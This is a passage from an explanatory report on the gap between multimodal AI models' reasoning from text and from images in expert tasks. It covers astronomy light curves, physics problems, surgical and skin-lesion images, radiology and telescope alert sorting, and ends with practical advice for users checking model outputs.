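| Recognises densely observed stars after the appearance hint | Yes | Yes, if the pulses are legible | Yes | Often not |

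The last row tests whether the model can infer from aliasing when the appearance hint no longer applies. A densely observed RR Lyrae star shows clean pulses, so a model that only matches plots to the words "dense scatter" will miss it.

The second column assumes that the model misreads the plot, which is one version of that explanation. If the model instead recognises the spacing too late in its computation, it should read the spacing correctly when asked, and improve when it writes the spacing down before choosing a label. The third explanation is the hardest to test by classification, and its clearest prediction is about the doubts. Asking for doubts is itself a mild hint, so the densely observed objects serve as a control there too.

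Several explanations could be true at once. A model might misread the spacing in half the plots and fail to recall aliasing in the rest. Either the table or the word "aliasing" alone would then raise d′, and giving the model both would raise it further.

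## Whether newer models, training or reference material close the gap

The light-curve test used models from late 2025, and their developers have since released several newer generations. If the gap shrinks with each release, users may only have to wait, but if it persists while other scores rise, the cause probably lies in how developers build or train the models. None of the studies described so far measured the gap on successive models, so the evidence on whether it is shrinking is indirect.

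### Successive models on the same physics problems

Xiang and colleagues made the closest comparison, testing two generations of models from each of three developers on physics problems posed in words and as images.

| | Words only | Everything in one image | Points lost | Share of score lost | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 41.8% | 23.2% | 18.5 | 44% | 800 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.4% | 53.0% | 14.4 | 21% | 800 |
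| Gemini 3 Pro | 58.9% | 45.5% | 13.4 | 23% | 800 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.0% | 66.5% | 4.5 | 6% | 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.5% | 30.0% | 28.5 | 49% | 800 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 74.0% | 46.5% | 27.5 | 37% | 200 |

In percentage points, the loss shrank a good deal for Gemini, somewhat for GPT and hardly at all for Claude. This measure understates the progress of better models, because they have higher scores in words and so more points to lose. As a share of the score in words, the loss fell in all three pairs, and by more than half for GPT and Gemini.

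Two of the three comparisons test the newer and older models on different problems, because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 answered the 200-problem subset and their predecessors answered the other 800. Gemini 3.1 Pro's loss of 4.5 points is a net difference of only nine problems, and the margin of error runs from a gain of about 3 points to a loss of about 12. The GPT comparison is more reliable because both models answered the same 800 problems, but the 4-point change in the loss could still be chance. The improvement is clearer among the problems that each model had solved in words. GPT-5 solved 45% of these when they were shown as full images, and GPT-5.4 solved 65%.

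Newer models improved least when the labelled quantities moved into the picture. This step matters most for plots such as light curves, which have quantities but almost no structure to read. GPT-5 lost 9.1 points at this step and GPT-5.4 lost 8.3. The loss rose slightly from one Gemini model to the next (5.0 to 5.5) and from one Claude model to the next (9.9 to 10.5). As a share of the score, it halved for GPT but fell only a little for the other two. GPT and Gemini improved mainly at reading the structure of a diagram, and Claude at reading the handwritten version.

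### Text and images in late 2026

Newer models still tend to do worse with images, though not all do. *Seeing Isn't Enough* reports that Gemini 3.6 Flash's score on an easier set of problems fell from 95.9% to 93.8% when the problems were given as images of text. On a harder set, its score fell from 82.0% to 77.8%, and the score of Gemma 4 31B, an open model, fell by 10 points.

*ChemArgus* (Guo, Cui and colleagues, 2026), the most recent broad comparison, tested seven models on competition-level chemistry problems, with partial credit for each step. The models received each figure either as an image or as a written description of what a competent reader would extract from it. They either solved the whole problem at once or answered one part at a time, with the correct answer to the previous part provided.

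| | Whole problem, description | Whole problem, image | Difference | Difference, one part at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61.5% | 53.8% | −7.7 | +3.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 34.5% | 27.5% | −7.0 | −5.7 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 36.0% | 29.3% | −6.7 | −7.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 29.8% | 23.2% | −6.5 | −6.1 |
| Grok 4.6 | 33.4% | 33.8% | +0.4 | −0.5 |
| MiniMax M3 | 26.2% | 27.3% | +1.1 | −1.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 46.5% | 48.5% | +2.0 | +0.6 |

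On full problems, four of the seven models scored about 7 points lower with images than with text descriptions, and the other three scored no lower. Part of this loss may reflect the descriptions, which list what a competent reader would extract from the figure and so work partly as hints. Claude Opus 5 did better with images than with descriptions when it worked on one part at a time, so trouble reading images can't be the only reason for its loss on full problems. Only one score is reported for each condition, so some of these differences may also be noise.

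Models now have little trouble reading clear print in images. *Transcribe, Then Reason* (2026) describes a test that put up to 48 invented facts in a prompt, as text or as a legible image of the same text, and asked a question about one of them. With extended thinking off, Claude Opus 4.7 answered 82.5% correctly from the text and 100% from the image. Its mistakes with text were small arithmetic errors. Plots and drawings are harder for models to read. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) tests models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, on the same function as a formula and as a plotted curve, and on the same network as a table and as a drawing. It reports that they do not read the two forms equally well.

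A search in early December 2026 found no comparison of text and image input for GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 or any Claude Fable model. The developers' announcements report other kinds of progress. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer from screenshots, compared with 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists vision among the areas that improved.

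Evidence on unprompted use is older still. The published light-curve results cover only the six models from late 2025. The newest models in the other studies of unprompted use described above are Gemini 3.1 Pro, which answered questions about film clips, and Claude Opus 4.8, which read Shin's written descriptions of chest scans.

### Training on problems with checkable answers

Much of the recent progress in reasoning comes from reinforcement learning with checkable answers. The model writes several attempts at a problem, a program compares each final answer with the known one, and training makes the text of the successful attempts more likely. The usual methods score each attempt relative to the others, so if every attempt fails, none is favoured and the model learns nothing from that problem. Because the program checks only the final answer, a lucky guess earns the same reward as a correct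 answer reached by reading the diagram carefully.

Developers also train models in this way on problems with pictures, and higher scores afterwards look like better visual reasoning. To test that inference, Xiang and colleagues collected about 8,000 physics problems that GPT-5-mini had judged impossible to solve without the picture. They trained one copy of a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on the original problems. They trained a second copy the same way but replaced every picture with a black image. Both copies then took the ordinary physics test, with all its pictures visible.

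| | Before training | Trained with pictures | Trained with black images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words only | 9.9% | 18.3% | 20.9% |
| Everything in one image | 6.4% | 10.8% | 13.0% |
| Points lost | 3.5 | 7.5 | 7.9 |
| Share of score lost | 35% | 41% | 38% |

The copy trained without pictures improved at least as much as the copy trained with them, even on problems presented entirely as images. Training did not reduce the share of its score that either copy lost when a problem's text was presented as an image.

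A model can learn from a problem even when the problem can't be solved without its missing diagram. The wording may suggest which law to use, what form the answer takes and roughly how large it should be. Some attempts will then be right, and training will reinforce the physics and algebra in them. To check this, the researchers also deleted varying amounts of the training text. On one set of mathematics problems, the largest improvement from training with black images was about 27 points with a quarter of the text deleted and nearly zero with all of it deleted. Removing only the numbers, the formulas or the answer options usually left some of the benefit, so the clues must have been spread through the text.

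On another set of mathematics problems, a second model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, gained 21.2 points with pictures and 19.1 with black images after it had learned the required answer format, so the models were learning more than how to lay out their answers.

Pictures helped in some cases. On the first set of mathematics problems, the same model gained 9.6 points with pictures and 3.9 without them, again after it had learned the format. Qwen3-VL-4B also did clearly better with pictures on two other physics tests. The models were small, and GPT-5-mini may have wrongly included some problems that a model could solve from the text. The experiment therefore leaves open whether this kind of training can improve vision, but it does show that a higher score on questions with images is weak evidence of better vision unless the researchers also report a control with hidden pictures or a smaller drop in score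 from text to images.

The same caution applies to the successive commercial models. GPT-5.4 scored 29.8 points higher than GPT-5 on the full images, but it also scored 25.6 points higher on the problems in words, so most of the improvement may come from being better at physics rather than at visual reasoning.

### Cropping images and running code

Developers can let a model work on the image instead of improving how well it sees. The strongest evidence for this approach is in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, which reports results on Chartography, a set of 100 tasks involving specialist charts such as survival curves, contour maps and wind roses. The models could only look at the chart and think in one condition, while in the other they could also crop the image and run code on the file.

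| | Looking only | Cropping and code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.6% | 83.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 36.6% | 84.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 42.6% | 86.2% |

The tools raised scores far more than moving from one model to the next did. All the models ran at the highest reasoning setting, so too little reasoning can't explain their poor scores without tools. They must have had enough knowledge of survival curves to answer most of the questions, and failed mainly because they could not read the charts precisely. This supports the version of the second explanation in which models misread the image.

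Tools also helped with pictures of mechanical parts. When asked to write code that reproduces a part, Fable 5.1 scored 0.437 without tools and 0.843 with them, where 1 means the reproduced shape matches the original exactly. With tools, it could draw its attempt and compare it with the original. Tools did not improve its score on long professional documents (85.4% without them and 85.1% with them), where the difficulty is more in combining information than in measuring it. *VIALS* (2026) reports that similar tools helped most models read images from biology laboratories much better, though the models used many more tokens.

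Having a different model read the image is less reliable. Guo and colleagues also let their models consult Qwen3-VL, which turned the chemistry figures into text. Claude Opus 5 scored 46.2% on whole problems this way, compared with 53.8% when it looked at the images itself. GLM-5.2, which cannot see images, rose from 23.5% with an expert's written descriptions to 52.0% with Qwen3-VL, probably because it could choose what to ask.

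Given the table of measurements, a model could also use code to fold an undersampled star's light curve at thousands of trial periods within seconds. But it would have to include periods shorter than the time between observations. If it searched only periods of three days or more, it might settle on the false period of 6.6 days and report it with more confidence than before.

### A reference library for surgical images

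A model that cannot recall what it needs could look it up. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested this with images from operations in *How to "train" a surgeon?* They built SurgKnowBench, a benchmark accepted for the NeurIPS 2026 conference, from 11 public datasets covering seven kinds of surgery. They first tested 17 models on it without any help.

They then chose 952 cases that models had done badly on and gave the models two tools. One was a general-purpose program that outlines and numbers the regions of an image. The other searched a library of 74,315 items drawn from surgical textbooks, clinical guidelines, narrated videos and annotated cases. They ran five of the models with and without the tools and kept the rest of the setup the same.

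| Task | Best of 17 models, no tools | Always giving the most common answer | Change with tools on hard cases, five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the instruments in view | 26.1 | 13.5 | +1.4 to +9.7 |
| Locate them | 22.7 | 0.0 | −2.4 to +10.9 |
| Say which instrument is doing what to which tissue | 4.9 | 1.2 | −2.2 to +3.0 |
| Name the current action | 27.1 | 17.6 | +4.6 to +26.2 |
| Name the phase of the operation | 24.8 | 29.9 | +0.3 to +3.7 |
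| Complete a safety checklist | 8.2 | 0.0 | −13.5 to +6.3 |
| Rate the surgeon's skill | 14.3 | 0.0 | −5.7 to +5.6 |

All scores have a maximum of 100. The first four combine the detection rate with the share of the model's reports that are correct. The score for phases is accuracy, and the last two measure agreement with expert raters beyond chance.

Without help, the models understood little of what they saw. None of them named the phase of an operation as accurately as a program that always gave the most common phase. The safety checklist covers what a surgeon should be able to see before cutting in a gallbladder removal. Several models matched the experts' scores on 71.2% of its items by giving the most frequent score every time. GPT-4o-mini often credited the surgeon with steps that the experts had marked as not achieved, and it matched the experts on only 15.6% of items, about half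 the rate of random answers. Three models with medical training did no better overall.

The tools helped all five models recognise instruments and actions, but the best score for actions on the hard cases was 27.6, below the 30.0 a model would have scored by always naming the most common action. Some of the benefit may have come from examples rather than knowledge, because the library included labelled cases from the training portions of the same datasets.

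The checklist is the better test of whether the models failed because they couldn't recall the criteria, since textbooks and guidelines state those criteria in words. Two models did worse with the tools, and the other three improved by at most 6.3 points. Zhang and colleagues found that models sometimes dropped a correct reading of the image in favor of a guideline passage. They estimate that 57% to 82% of the search engine's top results were relevant to the models' queries, so poor search results explain only part of the problem. Access to the criteria was evidently not enough for the models to apply them to an image, though with only 96 checklist cases the size of any effect is uncertain.

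Tools can also worsen performance. GPT-4o-mini's detection rate for "hold", the most common action, fell from 76% without tools to 7% with them. The tool for outlining regions returned nothing usable in at least 90% of those tool-assisted attempts. Across the models, successful and failed attempts averaged almost the same number of tool calls (2.32 and 2.36).

These results are weak evidence about the best current systems. Maier (2026) notes in *How to Train a Surgeon?* that the models that used the tools were mostly open ones with at most 78 billion parameters, and the only commercial ones were GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The study also did not check how much the models already knew about surgery. The instructions for using the tools included the statement "You do NOT have specialized surgical or anatomical knowledge", which may have discouraged the models from using whatever knowledge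 they had.

### A passing weakness or a lasting one

The speed of recent progress gives some reason for optimism. gen-ai.news' *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now tell you exactly where you screwed up* (2026) reports a test by the research group Epoch AI in which models look for mistakes in photographs of assembled furniture. The best model found 28% of them in November 2025, and GPT-6 Astra found about 80% ten months later. Much like the astronomy cases, the task requires a model to compare what it sees with what it knows, in this case about the correct assembly. Tools have also made it much easier for models to read charts precisely, and GPT-6.1 Sol applied competing rules as reliably as single ones in Kim and colleagues' written questions. A model that can read the plot, explain the effect and reason from one to the other should be able to spot an undersampled star.

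The strongest reply is that all these tests specify what the model should look for. The furniture test instructs it to find mistakes, and a chart question names the quantity to read. A library provides only what the model looks up, and code measures only what the model writes it to measure. Noticing that an effect matters when the prompt doesn't mention it is a separate ability, and it could lag while all the other scores rise.

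Developers could train models to notice such effects. Simulated light curves are easy to produce and their correct labels are known, so a program could reward a model for each RR Lyrae star it identified without a hint. But the experiment with black images shows how easily a model can get such rewards without noticing the effect. It might learn only that dense scatter means RR Lyrae and mislabel other stars, as GPT-5.2 did. Developers would have to include stars observed on many different schedules, then test the model on effects that were not in the training.

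Current evidence suggests that the trouble with reading images is temporary, at least for models that can use tools. It is unknown whether models are getting better at noticing. An easy first test would be to rerun the original 142 light curves on GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 with the physical prompt alone, once as plots and once as tables with code.

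## What the gap means for expert work

Exam questions usually contain a cue. A question about aliasing includes the word "aliasing", and a radiology question may give the patient's symptoms and a short list of possible diagnoses. In practice, an expert often has only the data and a narrow request, and much of the skill lies in recognising which effect matters. A high exam score is therefore weak evidence that a model will recognise the relevant effect without a cue.

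In *Assessing accuracy and legitimacy of multimodal large language models*, eight models answered 233 questions with images from Japan's board exam for radiologists. OpenAI's o3 scored 72% with the images and 67% without them, so it could have earned most of its score from the text alone. But models don't always depend so heavily on the text. In *Performance of multimodal large language models on image‐based surgical anatomy*, Lu, Cheng and Gopalan (2026) removed the context from 208 image questions for medical students, and ChatGPT-5.1 still scored 75.5%.

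A user can supply the missing cue as a hint, but someone who knows enough to write the hint usually suspects the answer already. An astronomer who can explain to a model that sparse sampling makes the light curves of RR Lyrae stars look like scatter needs little help reading one such plot. Writing the hint is worthwhile if it can be reused on a million light curves from the same survey. The gap does the most harm in one-off cases and with effects that nobody expected.

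### Right answers with wrong physics

Checking only a model's labels misses some failures. In Ren and colleagues' audit, one astronomer read 200 correct answers about galaxy spectra from six models and judged whether each stated reason was physically sound, fitted the spectrum and accounted for the answer. On average, 26% of the reasons failed.

| | Correct answers with invalid reasons |
|---|---|
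| Gemini 3 Pro | 14% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24% |
| Intern-S1-Pro | 25% |
| GPT-5.2 | 28% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 31% |
| Grok-4 | 34% |

The ranking is rough. If the sample was divided evenly, each model had about 33 answers, and the true difference between Gemini and Grok could be anywhere from almost nothing to 40 points. Only one astronomer judged the answers, so nobody knows how often a second would have agreed.

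The models made four main kinds of error. Some mistook noise for a hydrogen line, 200 to 500 Å from where the line belonged. Others reported that H-beta was much stronger than H-alpha in ordinary star-forming galaxies. Hydrogen gas in these galaxies emits nearly three times as much light in H-alpha, and dust would weaken the bluer H-beta more than H-alpha. Several models misread the ultraviolet lines of distant quasars as hydrogen. Models also confused narrow lines, such as those of oxygen, with the broad hydrogen lines from fast-moving gas near a black hole.

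A wrong reason does damage when someone uses more than the label. GPT-5.2 and Intern-S1-Pro, for example, gave the right answer about the distant quasar but took its carbon peak near 5,034 Å for H-beta. A program that calculated the redshift from their identification would get

5,034 ÷ 4,861 − 1 = 0.036

instead of 2.25. It would place the quasar about 500 million light years away, although the light has been travelling for about 11 billion years. The benchmark scored both answers as correct. Ren and colleagues warn that such answers give a false impression of understanding and could mislead later stages of an analysis.

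Even if a model made up its reason after choosing an answer, the stated reason is what a colleague would read and reuse.

A sound reason can be misleading too. Qwen3-235B had the second-lowest rate of invalid reasons, yet it detected none of the spectra with both hydrogen lines. It was right only about the 200 spectra that lacked them, and a model that always answers no can easily give a sensible reason when no is correct. An audit limited to correct answers cannot reveal this failure to detect the lines.

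High accuracy can hide the same problem. When Ren and colleagues asked the six models whether a spectrum came from an active galaxy with broad lines, four scored about 80% but detected at most 3% of those galaxies. They scored that high because they almost always answered no, and 400 of the 500 spectra had only narrow lines. Even Gemini, the most accurate of the six, found only 42% of the broad-line galaxies.

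### Chatbots and skin cancer

Newer models also have trouble with specialist images. *A 10-year-old CNN outperforms frontier LLMs for skin cancer diagnosis* (Lynch, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 on 200 skin lesions. Lynch, a dermatologist, gave the models an ordinary close-up of each lesion and a photograph taken through a dermatoscope, a lighted magnifier for examining skin. The models chose from six diagnoses or answered "unsure". Biopsies had established the right answers. The lesions were harder to diagnose than those in everyday practice, because even the harmless ones had worried a clinician enough to order a biopsy.

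For comparison, Lynch used Inception v3, an image-recognition network that Google published in 2015. He trained it further on 68,011 skin images for about twenty minutes, after removing every photograph of the test lesions and of the patients who had them.

| Correct first choice | Lesions | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 30 | 8 | 11 | 13 |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 25 | 25 | 18 | 24 |
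| Squamous cell carcinoma | 25 | 12 | 5 | 16 |
| Actinic keratosis (precancerous) | 20 | 10 | 12 | 9 |
| Mole | 50 | 16 | 33 | 37 |
| Seborrhoeic keratosis (harmless) | 50 | 13 | 6 | 26 |
| All | 200 | 84 (42%) | 85 (42%) | 125 (62%) |

Both language models mistook one melanoma on an ear for a harmless seborrhoeic keratosis and advised that the patient could go home without treatment. GPT-6 Astra called another melanoma a basal cell carcinoma with 95% confidence.

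These errors could come from unused knowledge or weak perception. The test can't show which, because Lynch did not ask the models how melanoma looks through a dermatoscope or give them written descriptions of the same lesions. The older network shows that the photographs contained enough information for a score well above 42%, but it had learned from tens of thousands of labelled examples, and the language models received none. The older network also could not explain any sign of skin cancer, so it would fail any knowledge check.

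The models' second choices suggest that they had some useful information about the lesions they misdiagnosed. GPT-6 Astra's second choice was right for 50 of the 116 lesions it first got wrong (43%), and Claude's was right for 53 of 115 (46%). A random pick from the other five diagnoses would be right about 20% of the time.

Each model also overused one diagnosis. GPT-6 Astra found all 25 basal cell carcinomas, but it gave the same label to 50 of the other 175 lesions, including 14 of the 30 melanomas. Claude Fable 5.1 labelled 53 lesions as actinic keratosis when only 20 were. GPT-5.2 had also overused the RR Lyrae label after a hint. Part of the problem may therefore be that the models give one answer too readily, which is separate from poor vision or missing knowledge.

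Giving the models a dermatologist's description of each lesion would help to separate the two explanations. If they did much better with the description, they probably had the knowledge but had failed to extract the signs from the photographs. *MedProb* (2026) instead uses linear probes to look for information that medical models fail to use. On some questions, such as whether a brain lesion has a bright rim on an MRI scan, both the model and the probe failed. The researchers attribute these failures to perception. That explanation is reasonable but not conclusive, because a linear probe can miss information that a model stores in a more complicated form.

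A larger study, in the July 2026 issue of *JAMA Dermatology*, compared doctors with specialist image models rather than chatbots. LaGrego (2026) reports in *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis* that 652 physicians worked through cases from a set of 1,117, choosing from nine diagnostic categories.

| | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Physicians with over 10 years of dermoscopy experience | 74.2% |
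| PanDerm, dermatoscope images only | 72.2% |
| PanDerm, with ordinary photographs and patient data | 66.3% |
| All physicians | 65.9% |
| Physicians with under 1 year of experience | 59.1% |
| Older image-recognition network | 56.7% |

PanDerm, a recent model for skin images, came close to the most experienced doctors when it had only the dermatoscope images, but did worse when it had more information about each patient. Extra context evidently helps only if a model can use it well. These results are not comparable with Lynch's because the cases and the number of possible diagnoses differed.

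PanDerm was also better than the average physician at separating benign lesions from malignant ones. It correctly identified 94% of the benign lesions, compared with 65% for physicians. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on benign and malignant lesions, was 82%, which implies that it caught only about 70% of the malignant ones, fewer than expert dermatologists did.

### Radiology and misplaced confidence

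In radiology, much of the evidence points to poor perception. *RadSight* (2026) reports that medical models writing up CT scans often overlook serious abnormalities or describe the scan as normal. It also tested basic visual skills and found several kinds of weakness. In *Visual Large Language Models in Radiology*, seven older models gave the right diagnosis in only 17.3% of 2,520 attempts, and accuracy varied with how much context they received.

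*Better Eyes, Better Thoughts* (2026) reports that models scored higher on general image tests when they wrote out their reasoning before answering, but lower on medical ones. Reasoning may do harm when it starts from a misreading of the image. To test this idea, the researchers add an expert-level model's description to the same image, or mark the region that matters. This is close to the comparison missing from the skin-lesion test, though both additions also give the model hints about what to look for.

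Better vision would not prevent every omission, since several models in Shin's test left out dangerous findings even when they had them in writing.

AI models have recently become much more accurate at radiology. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* describes two versions of a test called Radiology's Last Exam. In the first, from September 2025, radiologists were right 83% of the time and the best model about 30%. In the second, Gemini 3 Pro was nearly as accurate as the radiologists across 200 cases.

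The second version also scored confidence. A confident right answer earned full points, a confident wrong answer lost as many, and "I don't know" scored zero. Human experts earned 988.7 of a possible 2,000 points, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, earned 758. Several models would have scored much higher if they had answered "I don't know" more often. A clinician therefore can't rely on the model to flag which readings need a second look.

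A model's stated confidence can be almost useless for telling right diagnoses from wrong ones. *CardioLens* (2026) reports that Gemma-4-31B's average confidence on heart MRI scans was 0.897 when its diagnosis was right and 0.899 when it was wrong. Its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.90 as it received more images of the same patient.

### Where models do well: sorting telescope alerts

The best evidence that general-purpose models can do expert work on images comes from telescope surveys. Survey software subtracts an old image of the sky from a new one and issues an alert wherever something seems to have changed. Many of these alerts come from artefacts, such as those left by cosmic rays hitting the detector.

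In *Textual interpretation of transient image classifications from large language models*, Stoppa, Bulmus and colleagues (2025) tested whether Gemini 1.5 Pro could tell real changes from artefacts. They gave it written instructions and 15 labelled examples for each of three surveys.

| | Accuracy | Detection rate for real changes | Share of "real" labels that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | 91.9% | 94.5% | 88.5% |
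| MeerLICHT | 93.4% | 98.7% | 87.7% |
| Pan-STARRS | 94.1% | 93.1% | 95.4% |

Specialised networks commonly exceed 98% accuracy, but they need far more labelled images. On the MeerLICHT alerts, Gemini lost only about 1.4 points with six examples and 6.9 with three.

Twelve astronomers rated 200 of Gemini's explanations from 0 to 5 for how well they described the images, and the average was above 4. Gemini then rated its own explanations and tended to give low ratings when it had made a mistake. The researchers raised accuracy on MeerLICHT from 93.4% to 96.7% by adding a few of these difficult cases to the examples.

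An old model did well here partly because the experts had already described what to look for. The instructions explained, for instance, that subtracting two misaligned images leaves a black-and-white "Yin-Yang" pattern, and that a real source is round. Like the appearance prompt in the light-curve test, these instructions reduced the task to matching images to descriptions. The study is good evidence that models can apply an expert's description to thousands of images, but it didn't test whether Gemini would have thought of misalignment on its own. An observatory may not need that ability, since its staff can write the description once for each telescope.

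Written instructions can be enough without example images. In *Do Vision-Language Models See Dwarf Galaxies the Way We Do?*, Tanoglidis, Tan and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5-mini much the same instructions that volunteers had used to look for very faint galaxies near the Milky Way. It recognised 55 of the 57 known ones. Among candidates on which the volunteers had largely agreed, it found 89% of those they considered galaxies, and 95% of its picks matched their verdict.

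GPT-5-mini was less helpful with doubtful cases. It labelled 12,599 of the 43,677 new candidates as galaxies, which would shorten the list by about 70%, but it expressed high confidence in only 135 of them. Running it ten times on the same candidate did not produce a reliable score either, so it couldn't reliably rank the candidates that were left.

### Harder alerts and self-assessment

Models do much worse when they have to identify what changed. *AstroAlertBench* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 combinations of model and reasoning setting on 1,500 alerts from the Zwicky Transient Facility, a survey in California. The alerts included equal numbers of artefacts, asteroids, supernovae, active galaxies and variable stars. Claude Opus 4.7 with thinking on was the most accurate, at 60.6%, followed by GPT-5.4 at 51.1%.

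Every model correctly read all six measurements the researchers checked, such as an object's brightness. Chen and colleagues conclude that the later errors come from scientific reasoning rather than from reading the input. But those measurements were given as text, so the models could still have misread the images. In the first step, separating real objects from artefacts, the models scored 77% to 87%, while a model that called everything real would have scored 80%.

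The models labelled most of the active galaxies as variable stars, and none correctly identified more than 8% of them. The limited data may explain this. Each alert showed an object's first detection, without the light curve an astronomer would normally use to tell an active galaxy from a variable star, so a careful expert would ask for more observations. Human experts scored only 30.7% on a small sample of the alerts.

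The models were rarely so cautious. They scored their own reasoning from 0 to 5, and 11 of the 13 averaged at least 4 on more than 90% of the alerts. The more accurate models tended to rate themselves lower, but for most models, a high score on a particular alert was a poor guide to whether that answer was right. Turning on thinking made Claude Opus 4.7 almost 12 points more accurate, but it then gave nearly every answer a high score, so its scores no longer helped find its mistakes.

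Chen and colleagues also gave the closed commercial models a second try at 35 alerts on which each had reported low confidence. Claude Opus 4.7 corrected many of its errors and kept all its right answers. GPT-5.4 with thinking on fixed some errors but changed nearly one in five of its right answers to wrong ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash raised its scores for its own reasoning but changed no answers. Self-review had worked well for Gemini 1.5 Pro on the simpler task with explicit criteria, so a laboratory would need to test self-review on its own task before relying on it.

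### What users can do

The most direct remedy is to ask about relevant effects by name. Shin's models almost always reported the second finding when asked for all significant findings, and the instructions for telescope alerts listed the artefacts to look for. For light curves, a specialist could write a checklist of questions for the model to answer about how far apart the measurements are, which possible objects vary faster than that, and how those objects would look at that spacing. The checklist should suit the data, since a general list of common errors made Claude Haiku 4.5 slightly less accurate when Hou and colleagues tried it. It also can't cover effects its author didn't think of.

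Users may get better results by supplying the measurements as numbers along with any plot, and by letting the model run code on them if it can. Tables helped every model with light curves, though plots sometimes worked better for other data. Ren and colleagues tested the two formats separately, so the benefit of giving both is plausible but unproven.

For detection itself, a specialist model is usually the better choice when one exists. Apart from the skin-lesion result, networks trained on radio images of galaxies reach 91.0% on a task where Gemini 3 Pro scored 84.6%. Specialised networks are also fast. The Vera Rubin Observatory in Chile expects about 10 million alerts a night, and one copy of a language model, taking three seconds per alert, would need nearly a year to process a single night's alerts. Stoppa and colleagues suggest screening the alerts with a fast network and using the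 language model only for the interesting or ambiguous ones.

Anyone who plans to reuse a model's explanations should have a specialist check a random sample of them, including explanations for both right and wrong answers. The sample has to be fairly large. If about a quarter of the explanations are invalid, checking 200 gives a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, while checking 33 gives about 15.

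Each new instruction needs a new count of false alarms, because it may only make the model use one label more often. *CardioLens* reports that prompts with a clinical reasoning framework changed models' diagnoses without consistently improving them. The count also has to reflect how rare real cases are in practice. Going by the MeerLICHT figures, Gemini accepted about 11% of the artefacts as real, in a test where over 40% of the alerts were real. If only 100 of 10,000 alerts were real, Gemini would, at the same rates, find about 99 of them but also accept roughly 1,060 artefacts, so only about one in twelve of its "real" labels would be right.

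These checks need repeating when a supplier updates the model. Stoppa and colleagues reran their MeerLICHT test about six months later under the same model name, and accuracy had risen from 93.4% to 96.2%. That update happened to help, but a laboratory that relied on the earlier figure would not have known the model had changed.
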